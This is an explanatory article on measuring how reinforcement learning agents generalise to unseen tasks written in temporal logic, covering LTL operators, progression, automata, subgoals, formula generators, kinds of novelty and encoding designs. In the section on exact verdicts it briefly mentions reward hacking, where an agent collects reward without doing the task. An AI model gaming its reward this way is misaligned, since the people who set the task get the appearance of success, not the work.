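# Measuring how reinforcement learning agents generalise to unseen tasks written in logic

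## What does it mean to test an agent on a task written in logic?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The agent may master the tasks it practised and still fail at a slightly different one. To measure how far its skill carries over, a tester needs many related tasks, some for training and some held out from training, and a rule for deciding whether the agent did what a task required. Formal logic supplies both, because a program can generate almost any number of formulas, and each formula defines exactly which behaviour satisfies it, so a program can also check a record of the agent's behaviour against it. A task written as such a formula is called a specification. Success on a held-out task is called zero-shot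 generalisation.

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, give a typical case. A robot drives about a walled floor with coloured zones on it. It must reach the magenta zone while avoiding green and yellow, and then reach the blue zone while still avoiding green. As a formula, with one letter for each colour, this is

¬(g ∨ y) U (m ∧ (¬g U b)).

Plots of the paths several trained agents took on this task show that some drove through a forbidden zone, while others avoided the zones but took needlessly long routes. Judging each path conclusively against the task's logical formula requires a few definitions.

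### States, policies and runs

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most definitions add a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. For the robot, a state includes its position, its velocity and the locations of the zones, and the actions turn it or drive it forwards or backwards.

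A policy maps each state to probabilities over the agent's actions. When a policy acts in the environment for one episode, it produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The agent does not know the transition function. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the agent has only a simulator with two functions. One resets the environment to a starting state, and the other carries out an action and returns the next state. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy produces different runs on the same task. A test therefore estimates the probability that a run satisfies the specification by counting successes over many runs.

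Formulas are written in terms of atomic propositions, not coordinates or motor torques. Atomic propositions are basic facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the green zone". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. In the coloured-zone environment, it does this by comparing the robot's position with the boundaries of the zones. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, liken it to a set of detectors, similar to the object detectors used in computer vision. Applying L to every state of a run gives a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), ..., and this sequence alone determines whether the run is judged to satisfy the formula. A faulty detector can therefore make that judgement wrong even when the formula is written correctly.

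### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, and its original use was the verification of computer systems that run on and on and react to their surroundings. Its formulas start from atomic propositions and grow by the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and by operators for time:

- X φ holds at a step if φ holds at the next step.
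- φ₁ U φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds at step i if there is some step j, with j ≥ i, at which φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ: there is no step, now or later, at which φ fails.

Operators can be nested, so a few symbols can express many tasks. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) lists some for the same coloured floor: F blue (reach blue), ¬blue U yellow (stay out of blue until reaching yellow), and F G green (reach green and stay there forever). Swapping the operators in F G green gives a different task. G F green requires the robot to keep returning to green forever, so a robot that leaves green after every visit can satisfy it without satisfying F G green.

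The magenta formula contains one "until" inside another. It holds if there is a step at which the robot is in magenta and from which "no green until blue" holds, and the robot was in neither green nor yellow at any earlier step. In the English version, it is easy to miss that yellow is forbidden only on the way to magenta, and that the outer ban covers the steps before the robot arrives in magenta but not the arrival itself. If a yellow zone overlapped the magenta one, entering both at the same step would not violate the formula. Guo and colleagues include variants of the environment in which the zones move and overlap.

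Here are three short runs of five steps each, with the zone that the robot occupies at each step:

- The satisfying run: none, none, magenta, yellow, blue. Yellow comes after magenta and does no harm.
- The breaking run: none, magenta, none, green, blue. The robot touched green between magenta and blue, and its arrival in blue one step later repairs nothing.
- The unfinished run: none, blue, none, magenta, none. The early visit to blue does not count, because magenta had not come yet. The robot has broken no rule and still has blue ahead of it when the record stops.

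### Finite and infinite runs

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but an episode ends, after at most 1,000 steps in the coloured-zone environment of Guo and colleagues. This doesn't matter for some formulas. Toro Icarte and colleagues use only "co-safe" LTL formulas, whose truth can be guaranteed by a finite number of steps. F p is co-safe because once p has been true, nothing that follows can make the formula false. "Never q" is not co-safe, because q could still occur after any finite number of steps. But ¬q U p, "no q until p", is co-safe, so a task can contain a prohibition and still end. A formula is certain to be co-safe if its only temporal operators are X, U and F and negation appears only directly before atomic propositions. The magenta formula meets this condition once ¬(g ∨ y) is rewritten as ¬g ∧ ¬y.

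Co-safety guarantees that success can be detected in finite time, but it doesn't guarantee the same for failure. A robot that circles on empty floor forever does not satisfy the magenta formula, because "until" requires it to reach magenta eventually. Yet an observer could not tell at any step that the robot had failed, since it might still reach magenta later. On the infinite reading, the unfinished run is therefore undecided, because some continuations would satisfy the formula and others would violate it.

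Testers can also use a finite-run reading, which judges the record as though nothing followed it. The same run then fails. The effect is the opposite for "always". A five-step run without yellow satisfies G ¬y on the finite reading but leaves it undecided on the infinite one. The choice of reading therefore affects the scores. Guo and colleagues use three categories: success, violation, and runs that reached the time limit with neither. These categories distinguish an agent that runs out of time from one that drives through green, although neither succeeds.

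Some tasks can never be finished, however they are interpreted. One example is G F b ∧ G F g, which means "visit blue and green again and again". Any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies this formula or in a way that violates it. Jackermeier and Abate call such specifications infinite-horizon, in contrast to finite-horizon ones, which a robot can complete.

### Rewriting the formula as the run unfolds

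A program can reach these verdicts without storing the run. The technique is progression. After each step it replaces the formula by a new one that expresses what remains to be done. Toro Icarte and colleagues, following earlier work on planning by Bacchus and Kabanza, define it by a rule for each operator, where σ is the set of propositions true at the current step:

- prog(σ, p) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
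- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ).
- prog(σ, φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ prog(σ, φ₂).
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ₁ U φ₂) = prog(σ, φ₂) ∨ (prog(σ, φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂)).

The main rule handles "φ₁ until φ₂". It requires either that φ₂ is satisfied starting from this step, or that φ₁ holds now and the whole "until" formula is satisfied from the next step. A theorem accompanying the definition states that a sequence satisfies φ from step i exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula from step i + 1.

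Here φ stands for the whole magenta formula and ψ for its inner part, ¬g U b. On empty floor, magenta is false, so the first alternative is false, but ¬(g ∨ y) is true, so the second leaves φ. In green or yellow, outside magenta, both alternatives are false and φ becomes false. In magenta, the first alternative reduces to ψ and the second leaves φ, which gives ψ ∨ φ. Any run that satisfies φ avoids green until it reaches blue, so it also satisfies ψ, and ψ ∨ φ therefore simplifies to ψ. Such simplifications keep the formula from growing during the run, and *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses Spot, a standard software tool, to make them after every step.

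The table follows the three runs. Each cell gives the robot's zone and then the formula that remains after that step.

| Step | Satisfying run | Breaking run | Unfinished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none → φ | none → φ | none → φ |
| 1 | none → φ | magenta → ψ | blue → φ |
| 2 | magenta → ψ | none → ψ | none → φ |
| 3 | yellow → ψ | green → false | magenta → ψ |
| 4 | blue → true | blue → false | none → ψ |

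Once a formula has become true or false, it stays that way. Vaezipoor and colleagues base their training signal on this, giving the agent +1 when the formula progresses to true, −1 when it progresses to false, and 0 before either happens.

### The same formula as an automaton

Only four formulas ever appear in the table: φ, ψ, true and false. Make each of them a node, join them by arrows for the possible labels, and the result is an automaton, a small machine that reads the run one label at a time and is always in exactly one of its states. If no two zones overlap, it works like this:

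- In the starting state (φ remains), magenta leads to the halfway state and green or yellow leads to the broken state. Blue or empty floor changes nothing.
- In the halfway state (ψ remains), blue leads to the finished state and green leads to the broken state. Magenta, yellow or empty floor changes nothing.
- The finished state and the broken state have no way out. Whatever the robot does, the automaton stays where it is.

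LTL in general requires a Büchi automaton, which marks some states as accepting and accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the finished state is the only accepting one, and the automaton never leaves it, so reaching it once is enough. For "visit blue and green again and again", the accepting state lies on a loop that the robot has to keep going round. Jackermeier and Abate use a variant, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which also has jumps that consume no input. These jumps handle formulas like F G a, where the agent has to commit at some moment to "a from now on". Every LTL formula has an automaton of this type that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.

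The automaton also serves as memory. On empty floor, the right direction for the robot depends on whether it has already been to magenta, which its position does not show. The automaton's state records this, so a policy that looks only at the current pair of environment state and automaton state can carry out the whole task. In practice, the program updates the automaton's state with each new label during the run instead of building the full set of pairs in advance.

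### From automaton to subgoals

A path through the automaton from the starting state to an accepting state is an outline of a plan. Each arrow on the path is a reach-avoid task, in which the agent must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe region on the way. Each of these tasks is a subgoal of the longer specification.

Jackermeier and Abate make the translation exact. Take two neighbouring states on the path, qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁. The reach set A⁺ᵢ contains every label that moves the automaton from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁. The avoid set A⁻ᵢ contains every label that moves it from qᵢ to any other state. Labels that leave it in qᵢ belong to neither set. For the magenta task this gives two subgoals in order:

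- reach magenta, avoid green and yellow;
- reach blue, avoid green.

The nested formula is now a list that a robot can work through. If the task never ends, the list repeats, as in blue, green, blue, green. A formula that offers a choice has several paths and therefore several lists, which may not be equally good. Jackermeier and Abate give the example (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, in a layout where the route to yellow is safer than the route to green. Papers also define subgoals slightly differently. In *DeepLTL*, the reach set may contain alternatives, such as "c or e". *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) allows only one target per subgoal, with a possibly empty set of things to avoid, and selects among the candidate subgoals available at the automaton's current state.

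This step makes generalisation plausible, because an agent that has never seen a given formula may well have practised every subgoal in it. The agent might still struggle when the subgoals come in an unfamiliar order, in a longer chain, or with more zones to avoid at once.

### Task languages built for finite runs

Not everyone in the field writes specifications in LTL. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that temporal logics of this kind suit endless behaviour, whereas in robotics it is often enough to say what should happen within a fixed number of steps. The dissertation's language, SPECTRL, has four constructs. "Achieve b" requires a state in which b is true. "φ ensuring b" requires φ with b true at every step. "φ₁ ; φ₂" requires φ₁ and then φ₂, and "φ₁ or φ₂" leaves the choice open. The magenta task comes out as

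(achieve magenta ensuring avoid green ∧ avoid yellow) ; (achieve blue ensuring avoid green).

This text is already close to the list of subgoals. Jothimurugan and colleagues turn such a text into what they call an abstract graph, whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. In their warehouse example, a robot may go from A to B through either of two corners, but only one corner has a direct route to B, so an agent that picks its first subgoal for convenience can get stuck.

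A SPECTRL specification and an LTL formula can have the same English translation but classify the same run differently. Every finite run either satisfies a SPECTRL specification or violates it, so the unfinished run fails. An infinite run satisfies the specification if some finite beginning of it does, so SPECTRL cannot require something to happen infinitely often. "Ensuring" applies to every step of its part of the run, including the last, so a robot that enters magenta and yellow at the same step violates the SPECTRL version but not the LTL one.

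SPECTRL's basic predicates can also have numerical values that measure how fully they hold. For example, the value of "reach s′" can be 1 minus the distance to s′, so the value is positive exactly when the robot is near enough to count as having arrived. The value of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' values, and the value of an "or" is the maximum. Jothimurugan uses these values to derive training rewards that give partial credit.

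### What an exact verdict adds

In most reinforcement learning, a reward function defines the task, so the natural score is the total reward an agent collects. Jothimurugan and colleagues object that a reward function is used both to specify what the agent should accomplish and to guide it while it learns, and that these two uses interfere with each other. Designers add small bonuses for progress and penalties for near misses until training works, which makes the total hard to interpret. In the worst case, the agent collects reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Some tasks also can't be captured faithfully by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. "Go to t and come back to s" is one example, because the agent must move in opposite directions from the same spot on the road, depending on whether it is on the way out or on the way back.

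Even for very simple tasks, discounted reward and logical satisfaction can rank two policies differently. Jothimurugan and colleagues show this with a four-state process. From the start, one action is a gamble that leads with equal probability to the goal or a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, from which each further step reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Waiting is better for the specification "eventually reach the goal", since it succeeds with probability 1 rather than 0.5. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give the gamble a value of 4.5 and waiting a value of about 0.74, so a reward-maximising agent gambles. Changing the discount factor does not solve this, because a small enough ε reverses the ranking again.

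The example depends on there being no deadline. With a fixed horizon of H steps, a reward of 1 at the end if the run satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise, has the same best policy as the specification itself. Such a reward makes training difficult, but not testing, because an agent that succeeds only at the end of a long task, and at first almost never, has little to learn from. SpecRLBench separates training rewards from test results. Its environments return a reward of zero by default, developers train with whatever rewards they like, and success is determined by which propositions are true at each step.

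Theory cannot replace such tests. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a proof that, for infinite-horizon specifications in general, no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high confidence after a number of samples fixed in advance. This holds even for "eventually reach g", because a tiny change in the transition probabilities can turn the best policy into the worst. Such guarantees are possible for finite-horizon specifications. But the agents in this field are neural networks, and as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, generally loses its guarantee of convergence when a neural network replaces the exact table of values.

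Tasks can also be stated in natural language, which is more comfortable for people. Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on English instructions generalise somewhat to new ones, but object that someone has to assemble a large set of sentences for each environment and supply a reward function for each sentence. By contrast, a program can generate formulas, and each formula determines its own reward function. The task sets in their experiments contain up to 10³⁹ formulas, far more than anyone could write out or train on, so nearly every formula drawn from a set that large is new to the agent. Natural language can also be ambiguous. "Reach magenta avoiding green and yellow, then reach blue avoiding green" doesn't make clear whether yellow is still forbidden on the second leg or how to treat overlapping zones. Two human judges might therefore score the same run differently,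 while two correct programs evaluating the same formula would give the same score.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues make no strong claim about how easy that is for a lay person. Jackermeier and Abate point to work that automatically translates many English instructions into formal languages, but a translation can be wrong. The labels can be checked exactly against the formula, but a verdict of "satisfied" is no evidence that the formula captures what its author wanted.

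The research that led to the present tests began with teaching one agent several tasks. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their agent a fixed list of LTL formulas and used progression to find the parts that the formulas shared. From "b, then c" and "d, then c", for example, the program extracts the common remainder "c", and the agent learns three sets of action values in parallel, one for each task and one for the remainder. A formula outside the list and its remainders has no values, so the method could hardly be tested on unseen tasks. In 2020, Kuo and colleagues and Leon and colleagues separately studied how agents could follow unseen instructions in temporal logic. Kuo and colleagues gave the policy the formula and the history of the run, which a recurrent neural network processed. In 2021, Vaezipoor and colleagues replaced that history with progression. At each step, their policy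 receives the current state and the formula that remains, and the formula can be any over the same propositions, including ones absent from training. Several competing methods followed, mostly tested in separate environments with few kinds of task. Work in 2026 focused on the evaluation itself. SpecRLBench tests five such methods on a common set of 19 environment variants, and certificate-guided evaluation checks runs from a numbered family of tasks against a learned function.

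## In what ways can a test task be unseen?

SpecRLBench tests agents on formulas that they did not train on, whereas certificate-guided evaluation keeps the formula and moves the start or the goal. Both kinds of task are unseen, but they require different skills, so an agent that passes one test may fail the other. The table lists seven kinds of novelty, with examples from the coloured floor.

| What is new | Example | What the agent must already have learned |
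|---|---|---|
| A formula from the training generator | The same colours in an order that training never used | Every single subgoal, and how to pass from one to the next |
| A longer chain, or more chains at once | Six zones in order, after practice with at most three | A way of reading formulas that works at any size |
| A combination of "not", "and" and "or" | "Blue or green", after practice with "or" on other colours only | What the connective does, whatever colours it joins |
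| An endless task | Visit blue and green again and again | How to carry on after reaching a goal, or to stay there |
| An atomic proposition | An orange zone | How a description of a zone relates to the sensor readings |
| The position of the start or goal | The magenta formula, with the magenta zone further left | How to steer by the goal's position instead of repeating a path |
| The robot or its sensors | Four legs in place of wheels | How to control the new body |

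### New formulas from the training generator

A formula generator is a set of rewriting rules with some random choices. A test formula is in-distribution if it comes from the training generator and out-of-distribution if that generator cannot produce it. Vaezipoor and colleagues wrote two generators for their agent, LTL2Action. They ran most of their tests on a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each appearing on two squares, and gave the agent 75 steps to finish.

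Their generator of avoidance tasks builds chains by two rules, in which p and q stand for any letters:

- chain → ¬p U q
- chain → ¬p U (q ∧ chain)

Each use of a rule adds one step of the form "avoid p until you reach q". A training formula has one or two chains of one to three steps each, and two chains are joined by "and". No letter may occur twice, which rules out contradictions such as (¬a U b) ∧ (¬b U a), where each letter would have to come before the other.

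The other generator produces partially ordered tasks, such as F((a ∨ b) ∧ F c) ∧ F(c ∧ F d). A training formula has one to four chains of one to five steps, and each step requires one letter or, with probability 0.25, either of two. These formulas forbid nothing, so an agent can leave a task unfinished but cannot violate it. Neither generator can produce the magenta formula, which forbids two zones at once and includes green twice.

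New formulas are easy to generate. With 12 letters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 two-step formulas of the form ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) with four different letters, and 19,958,400 four-step formulas with eight different letters. But formulas with the same number of steps all have the same shape and differ only in their letters. All of them are chains of subgoals of the form "reach q, avoid p", and there are only 12 × 11 = 132 such subgoals. An agent that has mastered these subgoals still has to choose routes that suit the later steps, but it has little else to learn from another of these formulas.

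A large set of formulas does not guarantee that a random draw is new. Vaezipoor and colleagues expected the majority of test formulas to be new to the agent. If their avoidance generator picks the number of chains and the number of steps uniformly, one formula in six is a single one-step chain, of which there are 132, and another one in six is a single two-step chain, of which there are 11,880. Training for 20 million environment steps, in episodes of at most 75, presents at least 266,000 formulas. These would cover every one-step chain and about 98 per cent of the two-step chains, so roughly a third of the formulas in a fresh test draw would have appeared in training. The majority would still be new, but the repeated formulas would be mostly short and easy, which would raise the average score.

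### Longer chains and more chains

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested agents on avoidance formulas outside the training distribution. Some had one chain of six steps, and others had three chains of two steps each. Both kinds used all 12 letters, as did the largest training formulas, which had two chains of three steps each. The test formulas were therefore no larger than the largest training formulas and differed from them only in how the steps were arranged.

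The arrangement of the goals matters, though. A six-step chain forbids one letter at a time, and after three goals the agent is left with a three-step chain like those it trained on. Three parallel chains forbid three letters at once, whereas training never forbade more than two. The version of LTL2Action that reads the formula as a tree kept its average reward of 0.98 on the long chains but dropped to 0.57 on the parallel ones, on a scale where success earns 1 and violation −1. A version that reads the formula one symbol at a time fell from 0.97 to 0.40 on the long chains and to 0.67 on the parallel ones. Grouping both tests together as "harder formulas" would have hidden this difference.

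For partially ordered tasks, the larger test formulas had chains of six or seven steps, or five or six chains. On the coloured floor, the training tasks had only one chain of one or two steps, because the agent was rewarded too rarely on longer chains.

### Checking that a formula is new

Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. For example, ¬a U b is equivalent to (¬a ∧ ¬b) U b, because both are satisfied exactly when the agent reaches b without visiting a first. By the definition of "until", ¬a U a is equivalent to F a, although Vaezipoor and colleagues give it as an example of a task that no agent can satisfy. Their rules for avoidance tasks allow 1,019,898,132 written formulas. Every formula with two chains can also be written with the chains in the opposite order, which leaves at most 510,287,712 different tasks. The published count of over 970 million seems to include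 both orders.

Comparing the text of two formulas is therefore not enough. An exact check for a test formula φ and a training formula ψ goes as follows:

1. Form φ ∧ ¬ψ, which holds for runs that satisfy the test formula but not the training formula, and translate it into a Büchi automaton.
2. Search the automaton for an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop. If there is none, no infinite run satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ.
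3. Do the same for ψ ∧ ¬φ. If both searches find nothing, the formulas are equivalent and the test formula is old.

If a search succeeds, the path and the loop together describe a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. Spot, the tool that LTL2Action uses to simplify formulas, can do this check.

The environment may also make logically different formulas equivalent. F(a ∧ F b) and F(a ∧ X F b) differ only on runs in which a and b are true at the same step, so they are the same task on a grid with at most one letter per square. A tester can allow for this by adding G ¬(a ∧ b) to the formula in each search.

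A stricter check treats a formula as old if it matches a training formula after some renaming of the letters. A formula with four of the 12 letters has 11,880 possible renamings. Under this check, if training includes one two-step formula of the shape above, all the others of that shape count as old. Checking that no training formula is equivalent is enough to claim that the agent never saw the task, but claiming that it handles new logical structure requires a test formula with a new shape.

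### New combinations of "not" and "or"

An early experiment tested whether agents learn connectives separately from the objects they practise them on. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) trained agents on single instructions of three forms: "get a", "get something other than a" and "get a or b". Negation here differs from avoidance in LTL because the agent must reach some other object. Earlier work by Hill and colleagues, with instructions in English, had suggested that six examples are enough for positive instructions but that negation needs about 100.

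León and colleagues used 6 or 20 training objects, a separate set for choosing the network weights, and another for the test. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, each instruction contained a picture of the object, and the test objects were entirely new. In a second grid world, MiniGrid, the agents had practised "get a" with every object but "not" and "or" only with the training objects, so only the combination of these operators with the test objects was new.

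Reward alone could not show whether the agents followed the instructions, because an agent that quickly collects everything also scores well. León and colleagues therefore built maps with two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1. A reliable instruction pointed to the rewarded object and a deceptive instruction pointed to the penalised one. An agent that obeys should earn much more with reliable instructions than with deceptive ones, and they took a ratio of about two between these rewards as evidence of generalisation.

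With six training objects in the Minecraft-like world, a standard image network from Atari research earned 2.87 on new objects, where a random walker earns 1. A network whose filters divided the image exactly into the squares of the grid earned only 1.80. But with negated instructions on the two-object maps, the Atari network earned 3.82 with reliable instructions and 3.81 with deceptive ones, so it was evidently ignoring them. The grid-fitted network earned 2.20 and 0.44. Fitting the filters to the grid mattered so much that this network still earned 2.23 and 1.04 with its image-processing layers frozen at random values.

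These are averages over five training runs, and they vary widely. For "or", the fitted network earned 2.23 with reliable instructions and 0.57 with deceptive ones, but the standard deviation of the first figure was 4.79, so six examples are weak evidence for that connective. The agents also carried out longer unseen instructions, but a program split each instruction and gave the network one part at a time, so the network never had to process a long instruction whole.

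In grids and on coloured floors without overlaps, at most one proposition is true at a time, so few combinations are possible. If four propositions can hold in any combination, there are 16 possible labels. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a step that four of these labels complete: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The formula a ∧ ¬c describes the same four. An agent that receives the formula can apply what it knows about a and c even if it has never seen the two paired, whereas a list of labels does not show that structure.

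### From finite to endless tasks

LTL2Action's training episodes end as soon as the formula becomes true or false. "Visit blue and green again and again" never becomes either, so it never earns a reward, and Jackermeier and colleagues note that LTL2Action does not support such tasks. An agent trained only on episodes that end at the last goal has also never practised what to do afterwards. It must move back and forth between blue and green to keep visiting both, but stay in blue to satisfy F G b ("eventually remain in blue forever").

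A task that never ends has no moment of success, so the score has to change too. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the automaton visits an accepting state within 2,000 steps. In one of its tasks, a robot arm must move a cube back and forth between two positions without carrying it to either of two other positions. More visits indicate better progress, but no finite count proves that the arm would go on forever.

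### New atomic propositions

If training used 12 letters and the test formula contains a thirteenth, the agent cannot know which square the new letter refers to, because the name is arbitrary. Some methods cannot take such a formula as input, because they need new components for new symbols. León and colleagues point out that the method of Kuo and colleagues needs an additional neural network for each one. An agent can succeed without further training only if the instruction describes the new proposition, as the pictures in the Minecraft-like world did.

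Cloete and colleagues describe propositions with numbers. They build each proposition from a predicate and its parameters, such as pos(x, y, z) for "the gripper is at this point" or has(obj) for "the arm is holding this object". With colour as a parameter, an orange zone is a new value of a familiar quantity. PlatoLTL has a small network for each predicate, which converts the parameters into the code that represents the proposition inside the task description. Dividing the range into bins and giving each bin its own proposition would leave the agent with many propositions to learn separately, since ten bins per axis make 1,000 in three dimensions and twenty make 8,000. If the parameters were added to the sensor readings, the agent would have to work out which number belongs to which part of the formula.

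With this change, a four-legged robot among coloured zones succeeded in 94.9 to 99.7 per cent of runs, depending on the formula, and an agent on a grid in 85.5 to 99.9 per cent. The alternatives generally did much worse. Bins came closest on the grid, where each bin matched a square. The robot arm's success rate stayed near zero with the new representation alone, and rose to between 75.7 and 97.1 per cent only when training also rewarded the arm for getting closer to satisfying the current proposition. Without that reward, the arm had almost never succeeded by chance and so had little to learn from. An agent can therefore fail on an unseen proposition for reasons other than poor generalisation.

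The predicates must be known before training. An agent that has learned `pos` for many positions can try a new position, but it cannot work out what `has` means from that. The method also helps only if the truth of a proposition varies in a regular way with its parameters. A parameter drawn at random from the training range is almost certainly a new number, but it usually lies between values the agent has practised. Keeping a whole region of the range out of training would make the test harder.

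### The same formula with a shifted start or goal

In an inductive task family, the parameters change by a fixed rule from one task to the next. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define such families for reach-avoid tasks. The base task is T₀ = (G₀, η₀, Xᵤ), where G₀ is the set of goal states, η₀ the distribution of starting states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe states. A goal update turns one set of goal states into another, and a start update does the same for starting distributions. Together they generate the whole sequence:

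Tᵢ₊₁ = (update_goal(Gᵢ), update_init(ηᵢ), Xᵤ).

The unsafe states stay the same throughout, and no task may start in them or have its goal there.

The idea goes back to *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (2020), in which Inala and colleagues studied policies written as programs. Kushwah, Subramanian and colleagues extended it to any task in the SPECTRL language in a short paper, *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2023). They trained an agent on a base task and five others, each with the start and goals 0.5 units further right than the last, and counted how many further tasks it could solve. With one goal per task, the agent reached a success rate of at least 0.9 on 13 unseen tasks. With five goals in a row, it reached that rate on 7. The full paper, which has the same title (2024), describes the method, GenRL, which learns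 a rule that turns each task's policy into the next one's. The paper reports good performance when states and actions have few dimensions, but gives no theoretical guarantees. Subramanian, Kushwah, Roy and Bansal published the final version in 2025.

In an invented example, a car in task Tᵢ starts at (20 − i, 0) and must come within 1 unit of (20 − i, 10). In every task, an obstacle fills the rectangle from x = 8 to x = 12 and from y = 4 to y = 6. The formula is always ¬o U g, "no obstacle until the goal", and only the car's start and the region that counts as g change with i.

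| Tasks | x-coordinate of start and goal | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ to T₄ (training) | 20 to 16 | clear |
| T₅ to T₇ (held out) | 15 to 13 | clear |
| T₈ to T₁₂ (held out) | 12 to 8 | blocked |
| T₁₃ to T₁₉ (held out) | 7 to 1 | clear |

Without the obstacle, all 20 tasks are the same drive from different places, and an agent that steers by the goal's relative position can solve them all. With the obstacle, five held-out tasks need a detour that no training task requires. Neighbouring tasks can also be too similar. A car that drives to (15.5, 10) reaches the goals of both T₄ and T₅, so the shift should be judged relative to the size of the goal.

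Subramanian and colleagues also use five training tasks and fifteen held-out ones for their car, in versions that move the start, the goal or both. Their robot arms have four training tasks and six held-out ones. In their illustration, the car's start and goal both move left, but the printed update formulas move them in opposite directions. The formula ηᵢ₊₁(s) = ηᵢ(s + (C, 0)) moves the start by −C, while Gᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ + (C, 0) moves the goal by +C. The illustration is the better guide for rebuilding the tests.

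The difficulty of a test also depends on which tasks are held out. Subramanian and colleagues train on the first tasks of the sequence and test on later ones, so the agent has to extrapolate. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2026), an outline of doctoral research, Subramanian typically includes both the first and the last task in training. The unseen tasks then lie between practised ones, which is usually easier than extrapolating.

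Such a family covers a narrow part of what "unseen" can mean. Cloete and colleagues distinguish generalisation over the structure of formulas from generalisation over parameters, and they call an agent "single-task" if it generalises only over parameters. By that definition, an agent that solves all 15 held-out car tasks is still single-task.

### A new robot or sensor

A different body or sensor leaves the formula and the verdict unchanged, but the agent's inputs and actions may no longer have the same meaning, or even the same number of dimensions. Skill with formulas can still be useful after such a change. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained the part of LTL2Action that reads formulas in an artificial environment with a single state, where each action makes one letter true. Agents for the grid and the coloured floor learned faster when they were given this trained part. They still had to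 learn to move by practising in their new environments, so this was not zero-shot generalisation.

Even a small change to the sensor can affect performance. The Atari network that ignored negated instructions in the Minecraft-like world followed them in MiniGrid, where it earned 2.83 from reliable instructions and 0.44 from deceptive ones, again with six training objects. Its filters suited MiniGrid's squares of 8 × 8 pixels but not the other world's 9 × 9. MiniGrid also supplied the instructions through a separate channel, so square size may not fully explain the difference. The network trained from scratch in each world, as did Cloete and colleagues' agents for the four-legged robot, the drones and the arm. These results show that a method works with several bodies or sensors, but not that one trained agent can switch between them.

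## How does an agent act on a formula it was never trained on?

A policy network has a fixed number of inputs, but formulas vary in length and structure. An agent that follows unseen formulas must therefore convert any formula into an input of constant size, which the network combines with the robot's sensor readings to choose an action. The main designs differ in how much of the task they give the policy. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings supply the whole remaining task, DeepLTL and its successor StructLTL supply one sequence of subgoals, and GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL supply only the current subgoal. Giving the policy less of the formula reduces how much of its input can be unfamiliar, but also leaves it less information for planning ahead.

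### Encoding the whole task

LTL2Action treats a formula as a tree. At the root of the magenta formula, ¬(g ∨ y) U (m ∧ (¬g U b)), is the outer "until". Its left branch holds the ban on green and yellow, its right branch holds the rest, and the letters are the leaves. A graph neural network gives each of the 11 nodes a vector of numbers and updates these vectors in rounds. Vaezipoor and colleagues use the update

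x′ᵥ = f( Σᵣ Σᵤ Wᵣ xᵤ / nᵣ ),

where r runs over the types of edge, u over the nodes joined to v by an edge of type r, and nᵣ is the number of such nodes. Wᵣ is a learned matrix and f a fixed non-linear function. There are four types of edge: a loop from each node to itself, the edge to "not" from the part it negates, and the left and right edges of operators with two parts. Left and right need separate matrices because "a until b" and "b until a" are different tasks. After the last round, the root's vector serves as the code for the whole formula.

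Information moves up one level of the tree per round. With eight rounds, the usual setting, the root of a six-step avoidance chain receives the letters of only the first four steps. This need not be a problem, because progression removes completed steps and so brings later ones within range.

Each training episode uses a new formula, with the rewards of +1 and −1 described earlier. The agent is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy based on the current state and the remaining formula achieves as much reward as the best policy that remembers the whole run. The network therefore needs no memory, although the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

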